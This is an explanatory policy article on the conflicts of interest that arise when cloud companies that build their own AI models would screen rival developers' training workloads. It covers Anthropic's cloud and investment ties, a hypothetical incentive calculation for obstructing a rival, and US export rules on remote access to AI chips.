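# Conflicts of interest when cloud companies screen the workloads of rival AI developers

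## What does it mean for a cloud company to screen an AI developer?

Cloud companies rent out computers, and the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, are among their biggest customers. Since 2023, several researchers and at least one cloud company have proposed that governments use this relationship to oversee AI. The cloud company would identify its large customers, check what they run, report it to a public authority and, in some versions, cut off those who break the rules. "Screening" here means any of these tasks, and a screening duty is a legal obligation to perform them. Such a duty would create a conflict of interest for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest cloud companies (often called hyperscalers), because they also build AI models and own parts of other developers, so they would be screening both their competitors and themselves.

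### What the developer rents

A cloud company owns data centres, which are buildings full of computers, and lets customers use the machines over the internet. Most businesses want storage and ordinary servers, but an AI developer mainly wants AI accelerators, chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD sell. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design accelerators, but a developer can only rent these from the company that designed them, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission.

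To train a frontier model, developers need a cluster, a group of linked computers working on one task. In 2024, these clusters held thousands to tens of thousands of accelerators. During a training run, which takes weeks or months, the cluster processes large amounts of data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. The chips exchange results constantly, so they generally sit in one place, with fast links between them and a lot of power and cooling. After training, the developer needs accelerators again for inference, which means running the model to answer users' requests. Training and inference are both workloads, computing tasks that a customer runs on rented machines.

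Developers rent computing mostly because building their own data centres is so expensive. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each. Building a data centre means paying for land, chips and power connections before any model exists, and a cloud company can spread that cost over many customers. In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023), Microsoft described an early case, a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 GPUs that it had built for the exclusive use of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The FTC's staff found that OpenAI and Anthropic had so far used only cloud companies for large-scale computing.

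The sums have since grown. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in autumn 2026, and the newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it has committed to spending at least $276 billion with the three hyperscalers, even if it leaves the capacity idle. About $121 billion of this goes to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. The FTC has pointed out that all three develop their own AI models and products. Anthropic is also preparing to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which cites the same filing. Cloud companies can't screen work that a developer runs on its own machines, so a screening scheme that relies on them will cover less AI development as more developers build their own data centres.

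### Why regulators look to the cloud

A government that wants to know who is training a frontier model can monitor hardware more easily than data or ideas. Data is easily copied, and researchers publish their ideas or take them to their next employer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest account of how screening might work, bases its case on four properties of computing power (or "compute"). Few companies supply it on the necessary scale, a large cluster is a physical object that is hard to hide, its use can be measured, and its owner can cut off a customer's access.

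A cloud company can track how close a customer is to a computing threshold without opening the customer's files. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that anyone who knows the type of chip can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations, an operation being one multiplication or addition. If a customer has 100,000 accelerators, each completing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they complete 4 × 10^19 a second and pass 10^26 after about 29 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used 10^26 operations as its reporting threshold.

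Shutting a customer out is also simple, which gives the cloud an advantage over controls on chip sales. A provider can end a customer's rented access, but a government can't recall a chip once it has left the country.

Compute is still not a good measure of danger. Microsoft conceded in its *Blueprint* that a compute threshold is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do and would probably not last, because better algorithms get the same results from fewer operations. It proposed starting with such a threshold anyway and later replacing it with one based on capabilities. Egan and Heim also wanted the threshold reviewed regularly. The case for screening through cloud companies rests mainly on convenience, since they can already measure a customer's compute use and cut off access.

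### How the proposal developed

Microsoft, one of the cloud companies that would do the screening, proposed an early version of it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for a licensing system for the most capable models. Within about a week, Microsoft endorsed the idea and called for a second licence for operators of the data centres where developers test or deploy those models. It took the principle from the "know your customer" (KYC) rules in banking, under which a bank verifies who its customers are, judges how risky they are and watches their transactions for signs of crime. Similarly, a licensed data centre operator could help a regulator confirm that a developer held the right licences, and might report any use of compute that looked like a large training run.

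Microsoft was then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had invested billions of dollars in it. So from the start, a company offering to do the reporting had a stake in one of the developers it would report on. This does not prove bad faith, and the *Blueprint* called for developers to be able to choose among several licensed providers or run licensed data centres themselves.

Egan and Heim, writing in October 2023, had a different worry, which was that US export controls barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but nothing stopped them from renting the chips. Their scheme would apply only above a compute threshold, which they suggested initially setting near the amount used to train models such as GPT-4. The provider would identify each customer above the threshold and its ultimate owners, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and keep monitoring for use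 that didn't match the answer. It would report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile to the US Department of Commerce, and the government could order the provider to pause or stop service.

One of the warning signs on Egan and Heim's list is a request for much more compute than current leading models usually take. This makes sense if the concern is an unknown company with unclear funding. But a frontier developer planning a big step up would make the same request, and might well be making it to a competitor. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to share information with each other, to catch customers who split a large project across several clouds to stay under the threshold. They saw that US antitrust law might restrict such sharing between competitors, and asked the authorities for guidance.

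Biden's executive order followed at the end of that month. It directed the Commerce Department to make American providers identify foreign customers and report when one of them trained a very large model. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues built on the order, arguing that providers should apply the same checks to domestic developers and do more than keep records and file reports. They presented this as a model for debate, not a finished policy.

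### Four roles for the provider

In their scheme the compute provider (any company that rents out computing power for AI, hyperscaler or not) has four roles.

As a securer, a cloud company protects the developer's work from theft, for instance by guarding the buildings and networks where the model's weights are stored. As a record keeper, it records how much compute each customer uses, so that after an accident investigators can trace a harmful system back to the company that trained it. Cloud companies already do much of this because customers expect security and billing requires usage records.

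A provider acting as a verifier has the more active job of checking what developers say about their workloads. For example, if a law required developers to notify the government before any training run above a set size, a developer might rent a huge cluster and tell the provider that it was training several smaller models, none above that size. The provider would compare that claim with how the machines were behaving and flag a mismatch. Heim and colleagues think providers can often make this comparison without reading the customer's code or data.

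The enforcer acts on what it or others have found. It could withhold compute above the threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government. It could also take milder measures, such as capping or slowing a suspicious workload while someone investigates.

Some of these roles leave much more room for judgment than others. Few people will dispute a log of chip-hours, but it is much more arguable whether a pattern of use fits a customer's description. Slowing a workload during an inquiry also delays the developer, even if the inquiry clears it. Heim and colleagues want to keep verification and enforcement distinct, and they list what a government would still have to supply before providers could enforce anything properly: formal rules on when a developer may have compute at a given scale, channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of authority between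 the two. Where those rules are vague, the provider will end up deciding.

### The conflict of interest, in both directions

A screener can mistakenly stop or delay a developer that has followed the rules, or pass one that has broken them. It has a conflict of interest when it would benefit from either mistake.

By that standard, even a small specialist cloud with no AI models of its own has a mild conflict, since refusing a customer means losing revenue. Banks have the same problem. Egan and Heim recount that American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when nobody enforced them, and that reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. But banks don't usually compete with the customers they check, as the hyperscalers do with AI developers, so the banking model offers little guidance on that conflict.

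When the customer is a rival, a hyperscaler may gain from being too strict, because delaying a training run can delay a competing product. Competition authorities have concentrated on this side of the problem. The FTC's staff examined three partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic) and noted that the investors also supply computing resources that their own AI teams, their partners and unrelated developers all need. A cloud company in that position, they wrote, "might consider limiting access to computing resources" for developers other than its partner. The staff were describing incentives and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They said that any harm to competition would depend on factors such as the availability of substitutes. They also weren't writing about screening duties. Such a duty would make a commercially motivated delay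 easier to defend, because the provider could say that the law required it to finish a compliance check first.

A hyperscaler has an incentive to screen too leniently when the customer is its own lab or one it partly owns. Heim and colleagues give this risk more weight than the opposite one. Where provider and developer are one firm or close partners, they see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit when the model advances quickly. An in-house lab isn't a customer in the ordinary sense, but they insist that a company must not escape the duties by labelling its training runs as internal use. They suggest extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme, with rules on independence later and perhaps limits on the partnerships themselves.

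Heim and colleagues expect screening to have a limited effect on competition, since it would apply only to the few providers with very large clusters and only to customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This narrow scope should reassure ordinary cloud customers, but it does much less to reassure frontier developers, because the customers still screened would be the ones that compete with the hyperscalers. Heim and colleagues leave the detailed antitrust questions to other work, but they mention that many industries restrict what a platform's owner may do on it, which could serve as a model for the cloud.

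A cloud company can face both temptations with the same customer. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents machines to it and sells models that compete with Claude. A delay to Anthropic's next training run might help Google's own models but hurt its investment and rental income, and nobody can tell from the ownership structure alone which effect would be larger.

A cloud provider that screens AI developers can be too strict with rivals or too lenient with its own lab, and the leniency is harder to detect. A developer that loses access to its cluster knows at once and can complain, sue or try to move. If a hyperscaler lets its own lab's unreported training run proceed, the public bears the risk and has no way to find out. A regulator that relied on complaints would therefore hear a lot about excessive strictness and almost nothing about leniency. Fixing one problem can also worsen the other. Wide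 discretion to refuse service makes it easier for providers to stop a dangerous run, but also easier for them to harm rivals. Rivals are safer if providers can refuse service only on narrow grounds, but that restriction also gives a provider an easy excuse for leaving its own lab alone.

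## Who rents computing power to its own competitors, and would obstruction pay?

Four companies build AI models and also rent computing power on a very large scale to other AI developers: Microsoft, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI. All except SpaceX also own shares in developers they rent to. If a law required these companies to screen their customers, each company's temptation to use the screening against a rival would depend on how much it earns from that rival, as supplier and shareholder, and how much it could earn by taking the rival's users.

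### Who owns and hosts whom

The table lists the main ties that the companies had disclosed or announced by late 2026.

| Company | Models it builds | Labs it part-owns | Main rival labs it hosts | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | MAI | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic | About 27% of OpenAI (October 2025); up to $5 billion pledged to Anthropic, which must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft by May 2033 |
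| Google | Gemini | Anthropic | Anthropic | About $10 billion of Anthropic shares bought under a 2026 agreement, up to $20 billion more on conditions; Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Amazon | Nova | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI | $18 billion put into Anthropic by June 2026, up to $15 billion more on conditions; Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036; up to $50 billion pledged to OpenAI |
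| SpaceX | Grok | None disclosed | Anthropic | Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion by 2029 |

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is worth far more than Amazon paid for it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) adds up the entries in Amazon's quarterly report to a total of $18 billion invested by the end of June 2026. Three months later, Amazon valued the holding at $238.7 billion, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings. Most of this value is in convertible notes, loans that can turn into shares. The total is an estimate, since Anthropic valued the notes $15.7 billion lower than Amazon did. Even on Anthropic's figure, the holding is worth about twice what Anthropic has promised to spend on Amazon's cloud.

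Amazon also has ties to OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. In February 2026 it announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI, most of it conditional. In its third-quarter results, published in October, Amazon (2026) listed a new cloud agreement with OpenAI and the arrival of several GPT-6 models on Bedrock. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use Bedrock to access models from many developers, including Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok.

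OpenAI could not have offered its models there under its earlier terms with Microsoft, which for years was its exclusive cloud provider and had an exclusive licence to its models. Microsoft gave up these exclusive rights in stages. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27% of the company and had given up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In 2026 the licence became non-exclusive. OpenAI has relied heavily on Microsoft. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (what it spends directly on serving its customers) and close to half of its total costs of $34 billion.

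In November 2025, Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, and Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to the list of deals in *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Google and Amazon accepted caps on their ownership of Anthropic, which Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026) puts at 14.99% for Google and 12% for Amazon, though each investor can waive its own cap. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic describes the holders of its non-voting shares as primarily "strategic business partners". Because their shares have no votes, these suppliers can't outvote Anthropic's managers, but they still gain or lose money depending on how well the company does.

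SpaceX has no disclosed stake in Anthropic, and its deals are on different terms. Zinner estimates the rent at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026.

### How the customers depend on their suppliers

The FTC published its staff study in January 2025, when there were only three such partnerships to examine. The staff found that the cloud companies had received equity and, in some cases, a share of the developer's revenue, rights to be consulted on its decisions, or exclusivity over part of its business. In return for the investment, developers committed to spend much of it on the investor's cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to switch suppliers and give the cloud partner sensitive technical and business information that other companies couldn't get.

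Since then the partnerships have multiplied and begun to overlap. A developer with several cloud partners depends less on any one of them, but each new partner is another competitor that supplies it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases in the October version of Anthropic's prospectus, of which $389.9 billion would go to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. By that count, which includes the SpaceX deals at their full value, about four fifths of the money would go to companies that build competing models.

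These contracts are hard for Anthropic to leave. Zinner found that Anthropic can end its agreements with the three hyperscalers only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, although it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft never delivers the capacity. A slow compliance review would probably not count as a serious breach, so Anthropic could have to keep making its minimum payments while it waited for a competitor's approval.

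Some of Anthropic's financing depends on the companies that supply its computing power. Amazon will release a further $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Google's $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue and partly on conditions in other computing contracts. A delay in supplying capacity could therefore delay Anthropic's funding as well as a training run.

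Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers are also its competitors. In the passages Forlini quotes, it says they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and that what they learn about its business "could inform their competitive strategies". KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report from September 2026, quotes a similar warning to investors from an earlier draft, which says the three hyperscalers' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with Anthropic's because they are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors.

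These passages show that Anthropic, which has more bargaining power than almost any other customer, sees the conflict as serious enough to warn shareholders about. Anthropic doesn't accuse any supplier of mistreating it, and the passages aren't evidence that one has, since a company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong.

### The condition under which refusal pays

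If a provider refuses to serve a rival developer, some of the rival's users leave, and some of those move to the provider's own models or to another lab in which the provider owns shares. D, for diversion, is the provider's profit from the users who move in this way.

The refusal also has costs. The provider loses its margin on the rival's contract, M, which is the rent minus the cost of running the machines and minus whatever profit it makes by renting them to someone else. If it owns a share *s* of the rival, and the refusal lowers the rival's value by V, it loses *s* × V. Finally there is T, the profit it loses when other customers see what happened and move their work elsewhere. Refusal pays only if

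**D > M + (*s* × V) + T**

M depends heavily on how scarce computing capacity is. When capacity is plentiful, the machines the rival leaves stand idle and the provider loses the whole margin. In a shortage, another customer takes them within days, so M may be close to zero. D grows in a shortage because the rival can't find replacement machines and so loses more users.

A screening duty could lower the costs on the right-hand side. T would shrink if other customers believed that the law had required the refusal. M might shrink too. A provider that walked away from a contract would be in breach and could lose the minimum payments, but a suspension on legal grounds might not be a breach, depending on the wording of the cloud contract. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) inventories the 33 documents attached to the prospectus and lists financing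 agreements and a chip lease but no cloud service contract. Anthropic also redacted the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the capacity units tied to Amazon's.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A developer pays a provider $10 billion a year, and the provider cuts it off for one year. The developer can't find other machines and loses $20 billion in sales. The provider gains 30% of those sales, or $6 billion, through its own models. Half of that is profit, so D is $3 billion.

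The provider used to make $4 billion on the contract, a 40% margin. Because capacity is scarce, it recovers three quarters of that $4 billion by renting the machines to others, so M is $1 billion. Lost trust costs it another $1 billion. If it has no stake in the developer, the provider comes out $1 billion ahead. If nobody else had wanted the machines, M would have been the full $4 billion and the provider would have lost $2 billion overall.

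Now suppose the refusal lowers the developer's value by $50 billion. A provider with a 2% stake loses $1 billion on its shares, which cancels the gain. A provider with a 10% stake loses $5 billion on its shares, or $4 billion overall. If investors expected a quick recovery and the developer's value fell by only $10 billion, the provider with a 10% stake would break even instead.

The provider's net gain or loss also depends on the number of alternative suppliers. The table gives this figure in billions of dollars, assuming that each supplier can immediately replace a quarter of the capacity the developer lost, and that the lost sales and the fall in value shrink in proportion.

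| Alternative suppliers | No stake | 2% stake | 10% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | 0.00 | −4.00 |
| One | +0.25 | −0.50 | −3.50 |
| Two | −0.50 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| Four | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

For a provider with no stake in the rival, two alternative suppliers are enough to turn the gain from refusing service into a loss. A provider with a 10% stake always loses money by refusing, but it loses less as alternatives are added because refusal does less damage to its own investment.

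Even if the developer had broken the rules, a provider with a 10% stake would lose $4 billion by stopping it if there were no alternative suppliers in the market. A regulator that reduced the stake to discourage leniency would therefore also weaken the developer's protection from unfair treatment.

The example also covers only outright refusal. A delay of a few weeks would divert fewer users, but it would cost the provider much less, especially if the customer had to keep paying.

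### What the real figures suggest

Obstructing Anthropic looks like a bad deal for Amazon. AWS made an operating profit of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of about 39%. Anthropic's minimum spending averages $11 billion a year, so if the contract earns the same margin, Amazon makes a little over $4 billion a year in operating profit from it. Amazon would lose as much if its Anthropic holding fell in value by less than 2%.

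Amazon would also lose business as a distributor if it obstructed Anthropic. Marketplaces run by cloud companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, and Amazon runs one of the main ones. Few people who gave up Claude would be likely to switch to Amazon's Nova models, so Amazon would gain mostly through OpenAI, whose models it also sells and in which it has also invested. These disincentives don't protect a developer in which Amazon has no stake.

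Google's position is less clear, because Gemini competes directly with Claude and would probably win a good share of any users who left Claude. Cape Fear Advisors puts Anthropic's contract at about $16.5 billion a year, roughly 4% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so Alphabet could survive losing it. Google's stake in Anthropic probably discourages obstruction more than the contract does. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 valued it at close to $1.5 trillion, according to the analyst Nick Patience. If Google's stake were at its 14.99% cap, every 1% fall in that value would cost Google about $2.2 billion.

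Outsiders can't check how close Google is to the cap. Alphabet doesn't name Anthropic in its 2026 filings, as Cape Fear Advisors points out, and refers only to "a private company". A regulator trying to judge Google's incentives as a screener would need to demand figures that Google has not had to publish.

Microsoft has weaker reasons to protect Anthropic. Its $5 billion investment bought a little over 1% of the company at the February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, and the cloud contract is worth about 2% of Microsoft's revenue. Microsoft owns a much larger share of OpenAI. When a Claude user moves to ChatGPT, Microsoft may gain as OpenAI's shareholder and supplier, even if nobody switches to a model that Microsoft built. That gain is part of D in the condition above. A provider with no successful model of its own can therefore still have a motive to obstruct, and rules based only on in-house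 labs would miss it.

SpaceX has no disclosed stake in Anthropic, but it depends on Anthropic's rent. Cape Fear Advisors puts the Anthropic contracts at 63% of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX recently reported its first profit as a public company, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes to its AI business. Dropping Anthropic would be reckless unless SpaceX had another customer waiting or wanted the machines for Grok.

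If that happened, SpaceX would hardly need an excuse to cut Anthropic off, because either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice once initial periods run out in January and March 2027. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) includes a timeline showing that Anthropic could lose the capacity by early April and the end of May, before the long-term supply meant to replace it arrives. A screening duty would therefore add little to SpaceX's existing power over Anthropic. It would add more to the power of the hyperscalers, whose contracts run into the 2030s and seem to leave them less freedom to stop supplying capacity.

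### What rivals' trade with each other shows

The best evidence that obstruction doesn't pay is how much these companies still trade with each other. In the September draft of its prospectus, Anthropic had committed at least $252.5 billion to the three hyperscalers, and by November that minimum had risen to about $276 billion. The maximum for its SpaceX deals rose from $84.5 billion in the September draft to $120.5 billion in the October filing. Anthropic knew that these suppliers were also its competitors, and it would have been strange to sign the deals if it had expected to be cut off.

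The suppliers have a business reason to host everyone. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that he expected six to eight comparable frontier models to coexist within two to three years and most companies to use several of them, according to *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). If he is right, a cloud company that drove out one developer would make its own service less attractive to customers, and the next developer would hesitate to sign. This makes T large in the condition.

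But a developer with few choices will sign with a competitor even if it expects somewhat worse treatment than the competitor's own lab gets. The contracts are good evidence that suppliers don't refuse rivals outright, but weak evidence that they don't put rivals at small disadvantages, such as later access to new chips. The companies also signed these contracts when no law required a supplier to approve its customers' training runs.

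Scarcity is the main reason to think the balance could change. Jassy said in the summer that even with $220 billion of capital spending, Amazon would be unable to meet all its demand in 2026 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). In October he said that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as soon as it was ready. A supplier in that position can lose a customer and lose little rent.

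Anthropic may already have experienced some of this. Сизов (2026), in *Хмарні партнерства Anthropic стають ще складнішими через конкуренцію*, relays a Wall Street Journal report on the draft prospectus. According to that report, Anthropic was having trouble getting enough capacity from the three hyperscalers, which increasingly saw it as a competitor and not a customer. This is one side's account, and a shortage alone would produce the same trouble. A provider without enough machines can't meet every customer's demand, and outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether it chose among them by price, order of arrival or rivalry.

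A shortage of machines seems to be able to affect a developer's users quickly. Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. The survey doesn't show how many companies switched, and some of the limits came from the plans they had bought. Still, it suggests that D could be large if a supplier made Anthropic's shortage worse.

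Anthropic's smaller suppliers offer only partial protection. Patience notes that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a specialist cloud, after Lambda missed a deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion of capacity from another, Nscale, depends on financing that nobody has yet found. The worked example counts an alternative supplier only if it can deliver machines at once, and Anthropic could not rely on either company to do that.

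Anthropic is trying to depend less on any one hyperscaler. It has built software that assigns work to different chips across several clouds, and it has begun leasing data centres that outside partners will build and run for it, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years, Forlini reports. Once these data centres are running, losing any one hyperscaler should hurt Anthropic less. A smaller developer could not make commitments this large, and it would usually have neither a hyperscaler as a large shareholder nor several clouds competing for its business. By the worked example's reasoning, such a developer has more to fear from a hostile screener than Anthropic does.

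The protection Anthropic gets from its shareholders may not last either. Its non-voting shares generally convert into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, and the voting shares have had a public market since the listing. If Amazon or Google sold most of its holding while capacity was still short, it would have much less to lose from obstructing Anthropic, even if the cloud contracts and screening rules had stayed the same.

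## Which screening duties exist today, and whom do they cover?

American export law now makes cloud companies find out whether large customers of their overseas data centres have Chinese parent companies, and serving such subsidiaries at scale requires a government licence. Neither federal law nor the main state and European AI laws require a cloud company to check an American customer's training runs, although the federal government and California have both considered rules that came closer to doing so.

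### The January 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the cloud provisions of Biden's executive order. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its ultimate owners. They would also have had to report any foreign customer whose work could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, and give details of the training run. The department could have ordered providers to restrict or close particular foreign customers' accounts.

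This rule would have affected American developers only slightly. A provider can't know which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so an American developer would have had to show that it was American. It would not have had to disclose its training plans, and the provider would not have had to inspect anyone's code or data.

The proposal rested on two executive orders. The duty to identify customers came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the duty to report training runs came from Biden's order, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the legal basis for the reporting duty, but the 2021 order remained in force, so Commerce could still have finalized the identification duty. It does not appear to have done so, and a proposed rule is not legally binding.

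The revocation also undercut a second proposal, from September 2024, which would have covered domestic developers. Any company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or owning a very large computing cluster, would have had to report to Commerce every quarter. Companies such as Google and Anthropic would each have reported their own training runs, so neither would have had to judge a competitor.

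### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department eventually turned to export controls instead. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs those controls, had advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. A data centre could therefore let a customer use chips remotely even where shipping them to that customer would have required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

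The new rule, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, is in force and narrows this gap by regulating the chips in the data centre. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the US list of countries under an arms embargo. That list had 22 members in January 2025, including China, Russia and Iran, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS considers licence applications case by case.

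The company that needs the licence is often the chip exporter, but a cloud company also needs one if it ships its own chips to a covered data centre. If a data centre starts serving a covered customer above the threshold after the chips have arrived, the change of use counts as a new transfer, and the owner or operator may have to apply for a licence even if it had no part in the original sale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) highlights this point because it means a provider has to keep doing its checks after the chips are delivered.

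Data centres inside the United States appear to fall outside the rule, although BIS says the rule targets data centres anywhere in the world. A chip that an American company buys and uses in Virginia has not been exported, and the regulations define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. Other export rules still forbid Americans from knowingly supporting certain weapons and military-intelligence uses, wherever the machines are.

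In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more. A provider therefore can't protect itself by never asking who owns a customer. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence", which includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control by anyone in the listed countries.

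### How many chips reach the threshold?

A volume of computing power is "significant" when its aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the sum over all the chips, exceeds 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can theoretically complete each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. If the chip can work at several lengths, the highest result counts.

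Nvidia's H100 can complete about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Perkins Coie equated 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, which also works out to 15,800 each. It takes about 760 H100s to reach the limit of 12,000,000 TPP, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

This is a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations at the speed per chip assumed in the earlier 100,000-chip example. Renting them would cost about $17 million a year at an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, which is near the bottom of the range that Heim and colleagues wanted to screen.

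The threshold also measures capacity, regardless of how long a customer uses it. A customer could run 700 H100s for years without reaching it, while one with 800 would exceed it from the start. Biden's order used the total operations in a training run, which a provider can only add up as the run goes on. Capacity is easier to check because the provider knows how many chips it has assigned to each customer.

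A provider can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer over several sites, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Large clouds normally work this way, so a hyperscaler may have to count much of its foreign network as one facility. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest, and recommends that industry comment on how the rule counts linked sites.

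### Services that were already running

BIS issued this as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The rule came into force on 19 November 2026, and the comment period runs to 19 January 2027. A data centre that was already supplying covered customers above the threshold has 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". The deadline falls less than a month after comments close, so a provider would be unwise to wait to see whether BIS softens the rule.

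These providers were already in an uncertain position. Since November 2023, the regulations have required licences for chips going to companies with headquarters or parents in the listed countries, even when the companies operate elsewhere. In May 2026 guidance, BIS said that data centres could, until further notice, keep using chips they might have received without a necessary licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* (2026). The November rule also makes statements about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments that Morrison Foerster considers open to challenge. A cautious legal department could easily decide that serving a Chinese customer is no longer worth the legal risk.

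### What the provider must do

Of the four roles described earlier, the rule mostly makes the provider a record keeper and an enforcer. The provider must know who owns its customers and how much capacity they have, and must withhold service above the threshold unless someone has a licence. Applying for a licence also means telling BIS about the customer.

An exemption in the rule can also push providers into checking workloads. BIS left out "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users, on the grounds that they don't pose the same security threat. So a Chinese video company could rent 5,000 H100s to recommend videos without triggering the licence requirement, but using them to train a language model would trigger it. Someone has to establish what the company is doing with the chips, and the provider is in the best position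 to check.

Some chip licences contain similar duties. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped its presumption against exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 from the United States to China and began to consider applications case by case, on conditions set out in a separate rule. The company receiving the chips must run know-your-customer checks to keep prohibited users from reaching them remotely. If that company rents the chips out, Baker McKenzie reports, the applicant must also verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on them to users whom the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Applicants must give BIS a list of intended remote users in certain countries, according to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The company doing the screening may be a Chinese cloud company. If Alibaba, which rents out computing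 power and trains its own Qwen models, bought chips on these terms, it would be checking rival Chinese developers on behalf of the American government.

### Why the conflict is already live for Chinese customers

Suppose a Chinese AI developer rents 2,000 H100s from a hyperscaler's data centre in Japan. The hyperscaler can apply for a licence, cut the rental to fewer than 760 chips, or end the service. BIS decides whether to grant a licence, so the hyperscaler can't approve the customer by itself. But it can prevent approval by not applying, because the export rules don't oblige anyone to seek a licence on a customer's behalf.

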